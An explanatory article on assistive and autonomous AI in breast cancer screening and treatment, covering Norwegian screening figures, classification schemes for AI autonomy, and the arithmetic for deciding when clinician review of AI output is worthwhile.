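# Assistive and autonomous AI in cancer diagnosis and treatment

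## How does cancer care work, and where does AI enter it?

Artificial intelligence in cancer care is software that reads scans and tissue slides, estimates how a tumour will behave, outlines organs for radiotherapy, or gathers records and drafts documents for the people who treat cancer. Most of it is assistive, meaning that it informs a clinician who examines the case and makes the decision. A few systems complete some cases or steps without a clinician. How much a mistake harms the patient depends on the stage of care at which the software is used. It can be used at many stages, because treatment follows a long series of decisions by different specialists, each of whom relies on the previous specialist's answer.

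Breast cancer care includes every stage, from screening healthy women to years of follow-up after surgery. For example, a 58-year-old woman in Norway who feels well might go for her routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts.

### Screening

The first decision is whether to call a woman back for further tests, which screening programmes call recall. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes how this works in BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Two radiologists independently read the images and score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of malignancy). If either gives a score of 2 or more, two or sometimes three radiologists decide at a consensus meeting. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to consensus, 3.2% led to recall and 0.63% found a cancer. The median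 reading time was 25 seconds.

This is double reading, the usual practice in European programmes. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest it over single reading. They also suggest AI support for the two readers, but advise against replacing the pair with one reader plus AI. The evidence for both AI recommendations is of very low certainty. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. In an editorial that appears in Healio's *European breast cancer guidelines recommend screening every 2 to 3 years* (2019), the American professors Elmore and Lee put the US false-positive rate at two to three times that of some European countries.

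A false positive is a recall that finds no cancer. The woman goes through some anxious weeks, more imaging and sometimes a needle biopsy. A miss does more harm, because the tumour keeps growing until she notices a lump or has her next screen two years later. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. In the screening records used in *Three layers and two revelations*, interval cancers were on average larger, of higher grade and more often invasive than cancers found by screening.

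The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *More information about benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* gives rounded figures for 1,000 women who attend. About 30 are recalled. Of those, 24 turn out not to have cancer and 6 do. Another 2 women who got the all-clear develop an interval cancer.

| Of 1,000 screened women | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 6 | 24 | 30 |
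| No recall | 2 (interval cancers) | 968 | 970 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the test catches, 6 out of 8, or 75%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it leaves alone, 968 out of 992, or 97.6%. Neither number means much without the other. A radiologist who recalled nobody would have perfect specificity and would be right about 992 women in 1,000, while missing every cancer. (In machine learning, "recall" is another word for sensitivity. In screening it always means calling someone back.)

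The 75% figure also needs careful interpretation because it counts every interval cancer as a miss and every cancer found as a success. The institute notes that most interval cancers are fast-growing tumours that were too small to find at the time of the mammogram. Some of the cancers found would never have caused the woman problems, which is called overdiagnosis. The Cancer Registry of Norway estimates that about 12 of every 1,000 women who attend all ten rounds receive such a diagnosis. Nobody can tell which women they are, so doctors offer treatment to every woman diagnosed.

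Readers can always increase sensitivity by recalling more women. ecancer's *Fewer recalls associated with higher rates of interval breast cancers* reports that Burnside, Duffy and colleagues analysed more than five million screening episodes in Britain and estimated that avoiding one interval cancer would take 80 to 84 additional recalls. Recall and detection rates also vary between centres in Norway's screening programme. In the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Key figures and reports in BreastScreen Norway* for 2025, Telemark recalled 1.1% of women and found 4.0 cancers per 1,000, while Oslo recalled 4.1% and found 7.8. The women screened also differ between the two places, so differences between readers don't explain the whole gap.

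A new way of reading mammograms may be worth having even if it finds no more cancers than the old one, for instance because it saves radiologists' time. Researchers then test whether it is noninferior, meaning that it is not worse by more than a set margin. They fix this margin, the largest loss they are willing to accept, before the trial. Suppose the old method, with two radiologists, finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women and the margin is 1 per 1,000. The new method passes only if the confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data, includes no loss greater than 1 per 1,000.

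Showing noninferiority takes very large trials because cancer is rare among screened women. If both methods find 6 cancers per 1,000 women and the margin is 1 per 1,000, a trial with 10,000 women in each group gives a 95% interval of about 2 per 1,000 in either direction, and the new method fails the test. With 50,000 in each group, the interval shrinks to just under 1 per 1,000 in either direction, and the method passes. A failed noninferiority test may therefore just mean that the trial was too small. Passing doesn't establish that the methods are equal, and even a small difference can affect many women. Norway performed about 247,000 screening examinations in 2024, so a true loss of 1 per 1,000 would delay the detection of about 250 cancers a year.

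### From biopsy to follow-up

If the consensus meeting recalls the woman, a radiologist takes more detailed images and decides whether to sample tissue, and from where. Of every 1,000 Norwegian women who attend all ten rounds, 200 have at least one false alarm. Of these, 160 need only new images or an ultrasound, and the other 40 also have a biopsy. For suspicious lesions, the European Commission recommends a core biopsy, which removes a small cylinder of tissue, rather than using a finer needle to draw out loose cells.

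A biopsy needle can miss a breast tumour and take healthy tissue from beside it. The laboratory will then correctly report healthy tissue, even though the woman has a tumour. A biopsy result is therefore considered reliable only if it explains what the images showed. *Radiologic–Pathologic Discordance After Image-Guided Breast Biopsy* sets out this rule and explains that a mismatch may mean a cancer was missed or underestimated.

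A pathologist then examines stained slides of the tissue and decides whether it is cancer, what type it is, and how aggressive it looks (its grade). All later care depends on this diagnosis, but pathologists don't always reach the same one twice. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists reread their own cases after six months. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and only 53% of benign samples with atypical cells. A false diagnosis of cancer can lead to an operation on a healthy breast, while a missed cancer delays treatment for a patient who has no reason to come back.

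The pathologist also tests the tumour for receptors, proteins that determine which drugs can work. The European Commission suggests hormone therapy if 1% or more of the tumour cells have oestrogen receptors. A wrong result can deny a patient a drug that would have helped, or give her years of side effects from one that can't. A core biopsy is a small sample of a larger tumour, so some error is unavoidable. *Hormone and HER2-receptor status in breast cancer* compared biopsies with the tissue that surgeons later removed from patients treated in Düsseldorf between 2002 and 2005. For women who went straight to surgery, the two results agreed about 93% of the time.

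Radiologists and surgeons stage a cancer, or establish how far it has spread, from the size of the tumour, the nearby lymph nodes and, in some patients, scans of the rest of the body. For women with breast cancer, the European Commission suggests not doing these scans at stage I or II if there are no symptoms of spread, and recommends them at stage III. If the team sets the stage too low, it may treat the breast while the disease grows elsewhere. A patient whose stage is set too high may get harsher drugs than she needs, or her doctors may wrongly decide that it is too late to attempt a cure.

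The results then go to a tumour board, a meeting of cancer specialists that recommends treatment for individual patients. *Breast Immunology Network*, a proposal for organising care in Italy, lists the minimum membership: a breast surgeon, a radiologist, a radiation oncologist, a medical oncologist, a pathologist and nurses with breast cancer experience. *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes* (Brülhart, Geissler and colleagues, 2026) cites an average discussion time of 2 to 4 minutes per patient. Yet in seven of the eight studies that compared treatment plans before and after the discussion, the board changed 41% to 67% of the plans, mostly towards gentler treatment. Some of these were second-opinion boards, where one would expect more changes.

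The board recommends a treatment, but the patient and her doctor decide. Brülhart and colleagues found that the patient's own preference was the most common reason for treatment to differ from the board's advice. They also describe errors in the treatment of older patients, some of whom get chemotherapy when they are too frail to benefit, while others who are fit enough for it get none.

Many of these choices have no answer to look up. *Carcinoma arising within bilateral benign fibroepithelial tumors of the breast* describes a team deciding whether to operate a second time to check a patient's lymph nodes. The finding would not have changed the plan, which centred on hormone therapy, and the operation could have caused chronic swelling of the arm and loss of sensation. The team skipped the operation and kept her under observation.

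The surgeon, the radiation oncologist and the medical oncologist each decide how much of their own treatment to use. They weigh the risk that the cancer will return if they do too little against the harm of unnecessary treatment. *Guidance for Canadian Breast Cancer Practice* shows this balance for triple-negative cancer, which lacks the three receptors that drugs usually target. For very small tumours, the concern is overtreatment. At stages II and III, drug treatment typically starts before surgery.

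After that, she goes into follow-up. *Assessing the clinical utility of pre-operative neutrophil–lymphocyte ratio* describes a specialist breast cancer centre where doctors saw patients in person for five years after surgery. At each visit, the clinician who runs the follow-up, usually with a radiologist, decides whether a new lump, symptom or shadow on a scan means that the cancer is back. Missing a recurrence delays treatment, while a false alarm means another biopsy for the patient.

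### Routine work and high-acuity care

High-acuity specialty care is care in which errors are serious and hard to reverse. Most cancer care after the biopsy fits that description. Doctors can't undo a mastectomy or a dose of radiation, for example.

Oncology mixes such decisions with much routine work. In 2024, 95 Norwegian radiologists read each of those 247,000 screening examinations twice, and nearly all were normal. By contrast, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Norwegian Breast Cancer Registry* counts 4,460 women with a first breast cancer diagnosis in 2025. Mistakes in routine work can still cause harm. Further tests can correct a needless recall within weeks, but a cancer missed during a 25-second reading can go unnoticed for two years.

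### Three kinds of AI

Image classifiers are used in screening and pathology, where they take an image and output a score. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) studied one commercial product, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, which gives each breast a malignancy score from 0 to 100% and marks suspicious regions when the score is at least 10%. Someone still has to choose the operating point, the score above which a case counts as suspicious. If it is set to capture the top 5% of scores, the software flags 50 of the 1,000 women in the table, at most 8 of whom can have cancer. Segmentation models, which are closely related to classifiers, outline a tumour or organ to help plan radiotherapy.

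Some models predict risk or response, such as whether a cancer will return or whether chemotherapy will shrink it. They mainly help doctors choose a treatment. Oncologists already use simpler tools of this sort. The 21-gene recurrence score turns gene activity in the tumour into a number, and the European Commission suggests using it to guide chemotherapy in some women with hormone-sensitive cancer. AI models can combine more kinds of data, such as images, genes and health records. They are harder to check than classifiers. A biopsy can show within days whether a suspicious spot is cancer, but a ten-year forecast takes ten years to test, and any treatment doctors give because of the forecast changes the outcome.

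AI agents are systems that use a language model to plan steps and use tools. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with earlier medical software, which generally turned one input into one output. An agent can break a task into parts, look up a patient's records and the relevant guidelines, run an image model, and revise its plan based on the result. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes an agent that Erdur and colleagues built for brain scans. It calls existing programs to prepare the images, outline the tumour and measure its volume, and it can compare scans over time to assess how the tumour is responding. The team did not train the language model for this task.

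Agents suit the parts of cancer care that mainly involve combining scattered information, and some developers, including a Vanderbilt group profiled in AACR's *Eye on AI*, are developing them for tumour boards. An agent's errors can be harder to spot than a classifier's. If an agent retrieves an outdated pathology report at the second step, it can carry out every later step correctly and still produce a well-argued recommendation for the wrong tumour.

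## What separates assistive AI from autonomous AI?

A wrong recommendation affects a patient only when a person or another piece of software acts on it, so the quickest way to tell an assistive system from an autonomous one is to ask what happens if no clinician looks at the case. The software is assistive if the case waits, and autonomous if the patient gets an all-clear letter or a prescription anyway. This test doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is, so even a crude rule with a single threshold can be autonomous.

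### Who has to look at the case

*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* gives an example of assistive AI, a tool that classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or malignant. The doctor reviews the photograph alongside the tool's answer and makes the diagnosis, which the tool does not issue on its own.

In orchestration, software gathers records, calls tools, routes cases and drafts documents, while a clinician approves the clinical decision. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* explains that a person using an ordinary program for outlining tumours has to choose the program, prompt it, interpret the output and decide what to do next. An orchestrating agent chooses the tools and the order in which to use them. The patient is not treated until a clinician reviews the case, but the agent can still cause harm before then by sending an urgent case to the wrong queue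 and delaying it without any clinician's decision.

Semi-autonomous AI completes a defined subset of cases or steps alone and passes the rest to a clinician. Some writers call it partially autonomous or partially automated. The size of the subset can vary a lot. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* has a scale that runs from the radiologist validating every report, to approving only the complex cases, to approving none.

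Autonomous AI produces an output that takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. The standard example comes from outside cancer care. Abramoff, Tobey and Char, in *Finding a Safe, Efficacious, and Ethical Path Through the Development Process*, describe a system that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, with no physician interpreting the result. Their definition of autonomous AI also requires the system's creator to assume medical liability. That may be a good rule, but it doesn't belong in the definition, because the system would diagnose patients the same way if its creator refused liability.

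A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop supervises the system and can intervene, but the system doesn't need approval for each decision. A radiologist who signs every mammogram report is in the loop, while one who watches the monthly recall rate and can switch the software off is on it. The second radiologist can notice that the software has started to recall twice as many women as before, but will rarely catch one missed cancer among thousands of normal reports. The word "oversight" covers both arrangements, so a patient who is promised human oversight can't tell from that whether a person will approve the decisions in their case.

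Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, make the most precise distinction, with five levels: informational support, advisory support, human-confirmed execution, bounded delegated action and adaptive autonomous management. In human-confirmed execution, the software can prepare an order, but a clinician must give "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" before it is carried out. In bounded delegated action, the software can execute the order without that authorisation. The word "informed" matters because a doctor who releases sixty orders without opening any of them has authorised each one on paper without checking whether it is right for the patient.

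### How the main classifications differ

The oldest of the common classifications comes from radiology and sorts software by what it reports about an image. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, defines computer-assisted detection (CADe) as software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal. Computer-assisted diagnosis (CADx) software also assesses the disease, for example its likelihood, type, severity or stage. A CADe program marks nodules on a lung scan, and a CADx program also gives the probability that each one is malignant. Colonoscopy uses the same terms, and *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* reports stronger evidence for detection aids than for diagnosis aids or autonomous systems.

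Vara, a Berlin company whose software recently gained European certification to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, places autonomous AI after computer-aided detection (CADe) and computer-aided diagnosis (CADx). This order is chronological, since CADe products date from the early 2000s and most breast AI of the past decade has been CADx. CADx gives the radiologist more information than CADe does, but an autonomous reader reports the case in the radiologist's place. A CADx tool that gives a 99% probability of cancer is still assistive, because someone has to read its output.

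The word "triage" is used for both assistive and autonomous AI. The FDA's description of computer triage includes software that identifies normal scans so that no clinician needs to interpret them. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists "workflow triage" among systems whose recommendations a human approves. Buyers of a triage product therefore need to know whether it only changes the order in which clinicians read scans or also removes some scans from their list.

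The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies software for a more practical purpose. It maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes with which American doctors report their services, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* guides how those codes describe AI. Assistive software provides clinically relevant data but no score, classification or conclusion. Augmentative software produces a clinically meaningful measure, such as a risk score, that differs in kind from what went in. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches conclusions without a physician's involvement, and it has three levels:

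- At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must use judgement to implement or reject the recommendation.
- At Level II an action is impending, and a physician must have a reasonable opportunity to stop it beforehand.
- At Level III the software starts the action automatically, and the action continues unless a physician intervenes.

The AMA classifies a program that recommends a treatment and then waits for an oncologist as autonomous at Level I, though most people would call it assistive. The AMA does this because payment depends partly on who did the interpreting, and at Level I the software did it. But the label gives the wrong impression to a patient who wants to know whether a doctor will check the advice.

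The boundary between assistive and augmentative is also hard to apply. A malignancy score from 0 to 100% looks augmentative, yet Appendix S allows assistive output to include phrases such as "risk for". The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that applicants and reviewers had trouble with this boundary, which was one reason for a revision in May 2026. By then the panel had accepted 43 codes classified under the scheme, compared with one in 2021. The revision also clarified that a Level II option takes effect if the physician does nothing. The earlier text, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, left this unclear by saying that such an option "may require" a physician's action to implement it.

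In 2020, when most people divided medical AI into only assistive and autonomous, Bitterman, Aerts and Mak adapted the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists their five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. It objects to the idea that responsibility should pass from the doctor to the developer as the level rises, partly because so many people shape an algorithm that it is hard to call it autonomous at all. The objection is fair when the levels are used to assign blame, but weaker when they are used to describe who looks at a case.

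The comparison with cars is also weak in screening, because a backup driver sees the same road as the software, while a radiologist backing up a mammogram filter sees only the images that the filter passes on. If the software scores a cancer as normal with high confidence, the radiologist never sees it.

The newest of these schemes, from *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, July 2026), divides medical agents into three levels. An assisted agent (Level 1) answers queries or fills in report templates, and a clinician confirms every decision. A cooperative agent (Level 2) breaks a task into parts and calls tools on its own, but a clinician reviews the output before any clinical action. A fully autonomous agent (Level 3) runs a whole workflow, from checking image quality through diagnosis to scheduling follow-up, and calls a human only for exceptions. Zhu and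 colleagues conclude that no current system fully reaches Level 3.

At Levels 1 and 2, a clinician reviews every case, and the levels differ in how much work the agent does first. Level 3 is a large jump from Level 2, and software that closes normal mammograms falls between them. It does far less than a Level 3 agent, since it neither schedules anything nor diagnoses cancer. But no clinician reviews the mammograms it closes, so it doesn't belong at Level 2 either. A hospital could therefore truthfully report that it has no Level 3 systems while its software closes mammograms that no clinician has read.

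The table gives the closest match between the schemes. Some of the matches are rough.

| If no clinician looks | Term | Radiology | Payment codes | 2020 levels | Agent levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case waits, with a mark or score | Assistive | CADe, CADx | Assistive, augmentative, autonomous Level I | Data presentation, decision support | Level 1 |
| The case waits, with records and a draft | Orchestration | No category | No separate category | Decision support | Level 2 |
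| Some cases close and the rest wait | Semi-autonomous | Triage that removes normal cases | Autonomous Level II or III for the closed cases | Conditional automation | No category |
| The output takes effect | Autonomous | Autonomous reader | Autonomous Level II or III | High or full automation | Level 3 |

### Why one label can mislead

A system can do some tasks alone and not others, which a single label doesn't show. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report on medical equipment that divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. A modern radiotherapy machine is highly automated at execution, since it moves around the patient and shapes the beam by itself, but it doesn't select the treatment plan because a doctor has already approved one.

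By contrast, an AI agent for oncology can use its tools autonomously but only advise on treatment. Fan and colleagues describe an "autonomous oncology agent" built on the language model GPT-4. It can work alone to detect genetic features of a tumour from tissue slides using image models, outline tumours on scans, and search the medical literature and a database of cancer mutations. Its output is advice, so "autonomous" is accurate for the tool calls but quite misleading for the treatment. Fan and colleagues think agents that propose treatments should support the specialists' joint decision, not replace it.

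Wu and colleagues suggest reporting four things separately: what the machine can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the workflow can proceed without human input; and who approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. Their review is about medical robots, but the list also applies to software. An agent for tumour boards could be highly capable in the first three areas and still leave every approval to a doctor.

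The boundary between assistive and autonomous AI also depends on whether one classifies a system by its actions or its decisions. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, argues for classifying each function of a device separately, and places the turning point where the AI first acts on the patient's surroundings rather than only informing the dentist. A robot that guides an implant along a path the dentist has approved is past that point. On Liu and Liu's scale, the same robot would probably still be at human-confirmed execution, because the dentist authorised the operation. Their scale is more useful for judging oversight, since the robot cannot start without the dentist, while Shujaat's framework is a good reminder that a machine can injure someone even when carrying out a sensible plan.

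Finally, a system may be autonomous for only some patients. "Semi-autonomous" describes a screening programme in which software makes the final decision on some mammograms and radiologists read the others. The system is fully autonomous for the women whose mammograms no radiologist reads.

### One mammogram model in four roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from a system's capabilities. They define levels of autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For example, a hospital can give the user of a mammogram model a different role without changing the model's code.

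In a hypothetical screening programme, 800 of 100,000 women have cancer, the same rate as in the Norwegian figures. A model gives a high score to 720 of the cancers and a low score to the other 80. It also gives a high score to 9,920 of the 99,200 women without cancer. These numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that each radiologist, reading independently, would notice half of the 80 cancers that the model scores low.

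When the model marks suspicious areas on the image, two radiologists both read every mammogram. They overlook 20 of the 80 cancers that the model scores low and leaves unmarked, provided the lack of marks doesn't influence them. When the model serves as a second reader, it replaces one radiologist, and either reader can send a case to the consensus meeting. The remaining radiologist overlooks 40 of the same 80 cancers.

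When the model is used as a filter, it reports every low-scoring mammogram as normal, and two radiologists read the rest. When it is the sole reader, it decides every case. The same 80 women get an all-clear in both setups.

| Role of the model | Who reads the mammogram | Low-scoring cancers missed | What happens to the 9,920 healthy women with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | Two radiologists | 20 of 80 | The radiologists see a false mark |
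| Second reader | One radiologist | 40 of 80 | The consensus meeting discusses them |
| Filter | Two radiologists if the score is high, nobody if it is low | 80 of 80 | Two radiologists read their images as usual |
| Sole reader | Nobody | 80 of 80 | The programme recalls them |

The filter and the sole reader miss the same low-scoring cancers, but a false alarm from the filter only gives a woman the reading she would have had anyway, while one from the sole reader leads to her being recalled. The sole reader would recall 10.6% of all the women, compared with 3.2% in Norway. It could still find more cancers overall than the filter, because no radiologist could dismiss any of the 720 cancers it scores correctly.

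The filter closes 89,360 mammograms and is right about 99.9% of them, which still allows for 80 missed cancers. A real programme would set a lower threshold for a filter than for a marker or second reader, so that fewer cancers fell below it, and accept that radiologists would have more mammograms to read. So a study of a model as a marker or second reader can't, by itself, establish that it is safe as a filter. In those roles, a radiologist still reads the mammograms that a filter would close, and can catch the model's mistakes.

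### Agentic products under close supervision

In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) examined how much healthcare products described as agentic actually do on their own. Between August and December 2025, they interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop these systems, bring them into hospitals or use them. The interviews covered what "agentic" means, how much the systems do without supervision, and when people trust them.

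Nearly every participant said that current systems need ongoing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One researcher called them "0% autonomous". A developer of AI for healthcare warned that even adding a patient's history to the permanent record without review would lead to terrible mistakes, given enough patients. The successes participants described were mostly assistive or administrative. For example, one program helps clinicians adjust the settings of electrodes implanted in the brain in five minutes instead of fifteen, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Another participant preferred the term "AI in the loop", meaning that software monitors and summarises while people make all the decisions.

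Participants also disagreed about what "agentic" means. Developers tended to mean software that plans, divides up a task and uses tools. Clinicians and the people who install these systems more often meant software that automates a workflow with fixed steps. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues see a contradiction between vendors presenting products as increasingly agentic and those products operating under close supervision. Separating planning from authority resolves part of this contradiction, because an agent that plans ten steps alone and then waits for a signature is both agentic and supervised. However, a vendor that advertises autonomous clinical reasoning is promising something the participants did not see in use.

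The study is good evidence of how people close to the technology saw it in late 2025, but weaker evidence of what the products did, because the researchers relied on participants' accounts and didn't observe the systems at work. Most participants came from universities, academic hospitals or technology companies. Only two, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, are listed as clinical end users. A single round of interviews also can't support the paper's suggestion that autonomy in practice is decreasing.

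Its statement that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical care is too strong. The retinopathy system is a long-standing exception. The researchers recruited people familiar with agentic AI, who were probably thinking of newer systems based on language models. "Nearly always supervised" seems a fair description of those systems in 2025.

In October 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reported that the company Doctronic was testing "AI-assisted prescription renewals" in Utah. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, mentioned the test while discussing "semi-autonomous use cases". A patient cannot tell from either phrase whether a doctor will look at the renewal before the pharmacy fills it.

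## Why does low tolerance for error keep humans in charge?

Hospitals usually want a doctor to check an AI's output before it reaches a patient, because an error in cancer care can shorten a patient's life by years. But doctors make errors too, and checking takes time they could spend on other patients. The fuller argument for caution depends on three claims: errors do more harm than the time lost to checking, it takes a great many cases to prove that a system rarely makes errors, and a system that passes the test can get worse later without anyone noticing. The first claim is true for only some tasks. The other two are stronger, especially where patients are few and mistakes take years to surface.

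### How sure a doctor needs to be

Doctors had to decide how much error to accept long before AI, because they often have to treat people without knowing for certain what is wrong with them. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the standard way to think about this, which comes from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Let B be the net benefit of treating a person who has the disease, compared with leaving that person untreated. Let H be the net harm of treating a person who doesn't have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger whenever p is above the treatment threshold:

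p* = H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treatment equals the harm, the doctor should treat a patient whose probability of having the disease is above 50%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold falls to 10%, so the doctor should treat some patients who probably don't have the disease.

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples from practice. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. Before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot in the lung, they want to be nearly 100% certain. Under the formula, a threshold of 95% would mean that needless chemotherapy does 19 times as much harm as necessary chemotherapy does good, which is hard to believe of a cancer that responds to the drugs. The formula probably applies only when no further test is available, and a doctor can usually biopsy a lung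 lesion, which makes sense to do before treating it.

The threshold also depends on what the patient cares about. Suppose a disease causes a serious complication in 40% of untreated patients. Treatment prevents half of these complications, lowering the risk by 20 percentage points, but causes an equally serious one in 2% of the people who receive it. The threshold is 2% divided by 20%, or 10%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for patients who mind one kind of harm more than the other. If a patient dreads the treatment's complication twice as much as the disease's, the threshold doubles to 20%.

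Much of oncology needs a different version of the threshold. After breast surgery, for example, a woman may take chemotherapy to prevent a relapse, so the doctor needs to judge how likely the disease is to return rather than whether she has it. For such decisions, Djulbegovic and colleagues set a threshold for the risk of the bad outcome, equal to the treatment's harm divided by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. If chemotherapy seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents a third of relapses, it is worth giving when the risk of relapse is above 6%.

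Software could do all of this arithmetic. The threshold changes when errors are more harmful, but a person doesn't necessarily have to apply it. Someone still has to ask the patient about her preferences, and someone has to make sure that the software's score is a probability, since a score of 80 may not mean that 80% of such patients have cancer. Beyond that, the case for human involvement depends on whether checking the output prevents enough harm to justify the effort.

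### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an AI has produced an output and a clinician could review it before it takes effect. Let e be the share of cases with a harmful AI error, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, L the harm of one error and R the cost of one review. On average, a review prevents e × c × L of harm, so it is worth doing when:

e × c × L > R

The two cases in the table are illustrative. The unit of harm is the reader-minute, so L = 10,000 means that one error does as much harm as taking a specialist away from other patients for 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work.

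| | Filter that closes normal mammograms | AI that drafts treatment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors (e) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Share the reviewer catches (c) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm of one error (L) | 10,000 minutes | 10,000 minutes |
| Harm prevented per review | 0.5 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Cost of one review (R) | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Is review worth it? | No | Yes |
| Error rate at which review breaks even | 1 in 5,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

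Even a low tolerance for error doesn't justify reviewing everything. A missed cancer is equally harmful in both columns, but the filter makes so few errors that a radiologist would have to read 20,000 closed mammograms to catch one. That would take 20,000 minutes and prevent harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes of work.

The conclusion about treatment plans is much more secure than the one about mammograms. Reviewing the plans would still be worthwhile if an error did only a sixth as much harm. The conclusion that radiologists need not read the mammograms the filter closes would reverse if a missed cancer were a little more than twice as harmful as assumed. It would also reverse if a reading took 25 seconds, the Norwegian median, because that is less than the half-minute's worth of harm a reading prevents. It also depends on the filter missing very few cancers. The hypothetical filter described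 earlier closed 89,360 mammograms and missed 80 cancers, about 9 in 10,000. At that rate, a reading prevents 4.5 minutes' worth of harm, so a radiologist should certainly read the mammograms.

Factories have used a similar rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out that a manufacturer should inspect either every incoming part or none, depending on how the share of defective parts compares with the ratio of the cost of inspecting a part to the cost of letting a defect through. Papadakis, an engineer who compared this rule with practice in several manufacturing cases, stresses that it assumes continuous monitoring and a stable process. Manufacturers hoped to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of the cases they never improved them enough.

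The review rule doesn't fully account for the fact that reviewers catch more errors if they look for longer, which matters in a clinic. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper about office work with AI, treats checking as a search in which reviewers find less in each extra minute than in the one before. Checking is then not worthwhile if the error rate is below a threshold, which is the average time needed to find an error divided by the harm of an undetected error minus the time needed to repair one. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, an undetected error does harm equivalent to 600 minutes, and a repair takes 10 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%.

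Lijo's model assumes that a reviewer knows how often the AI errs and spends exactly as long on checking as is worthwhile. While the AI's error rate is above the break-even rate, improving the AI reduces the time spent checking but doesn't change the share of all outputs that still contain an error after review. If a hospital halved the error rate of its treatment-planning software, its doctors might finish sooner and its patients might be no safer.

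Reviewers do worse when they overrate the AI. In Lijo's experiment, one AI checked another's business briefs, each with nine figures. When Lijo gave the checker an error rate for the drafter that was a tenth of the real one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the real rate. The experiment involved no people, and human reviewers may behave differently. But anyone deciding how much to check, if at all, needs to know the real error rate, which is hard to establish when errors are rare.

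### How many clean cases does proof take?

If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it handles n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, and said that it works for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above 3% with 95% confidence, but a rate just under 3% could still be too high for a complication as serious as a cut bile duct.

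To show that an AI errs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, its developer needs about 30,000 cases without an error. A single error raises the requirement to roughly 47,000 cases. A system that only just meets the standard has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error, and a system that errs one-tenth as often has about a 74% chance.

The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that nobody saw in the trials, and that this can make them look more common than they are. An AI that made no errors in 300 cases might be nearly perfect, but 300 cases are too few to distinguish it from one that errs 1% of the time.

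Screening programmes can collect 30,000 cases quickly. At its 2024 rate, Norway performs that many examinations in about six weeks, though it takes another two years to learn which of the women had cancer. Collecting 30,000 treatment decisions takes much longer. Even for breast cancer, one of the most common cancers, Norway has 4,460 first diagnoses a year and would need almost seven years of patients. For a rare cancer with 100 new patients a year, it would take 300 years.

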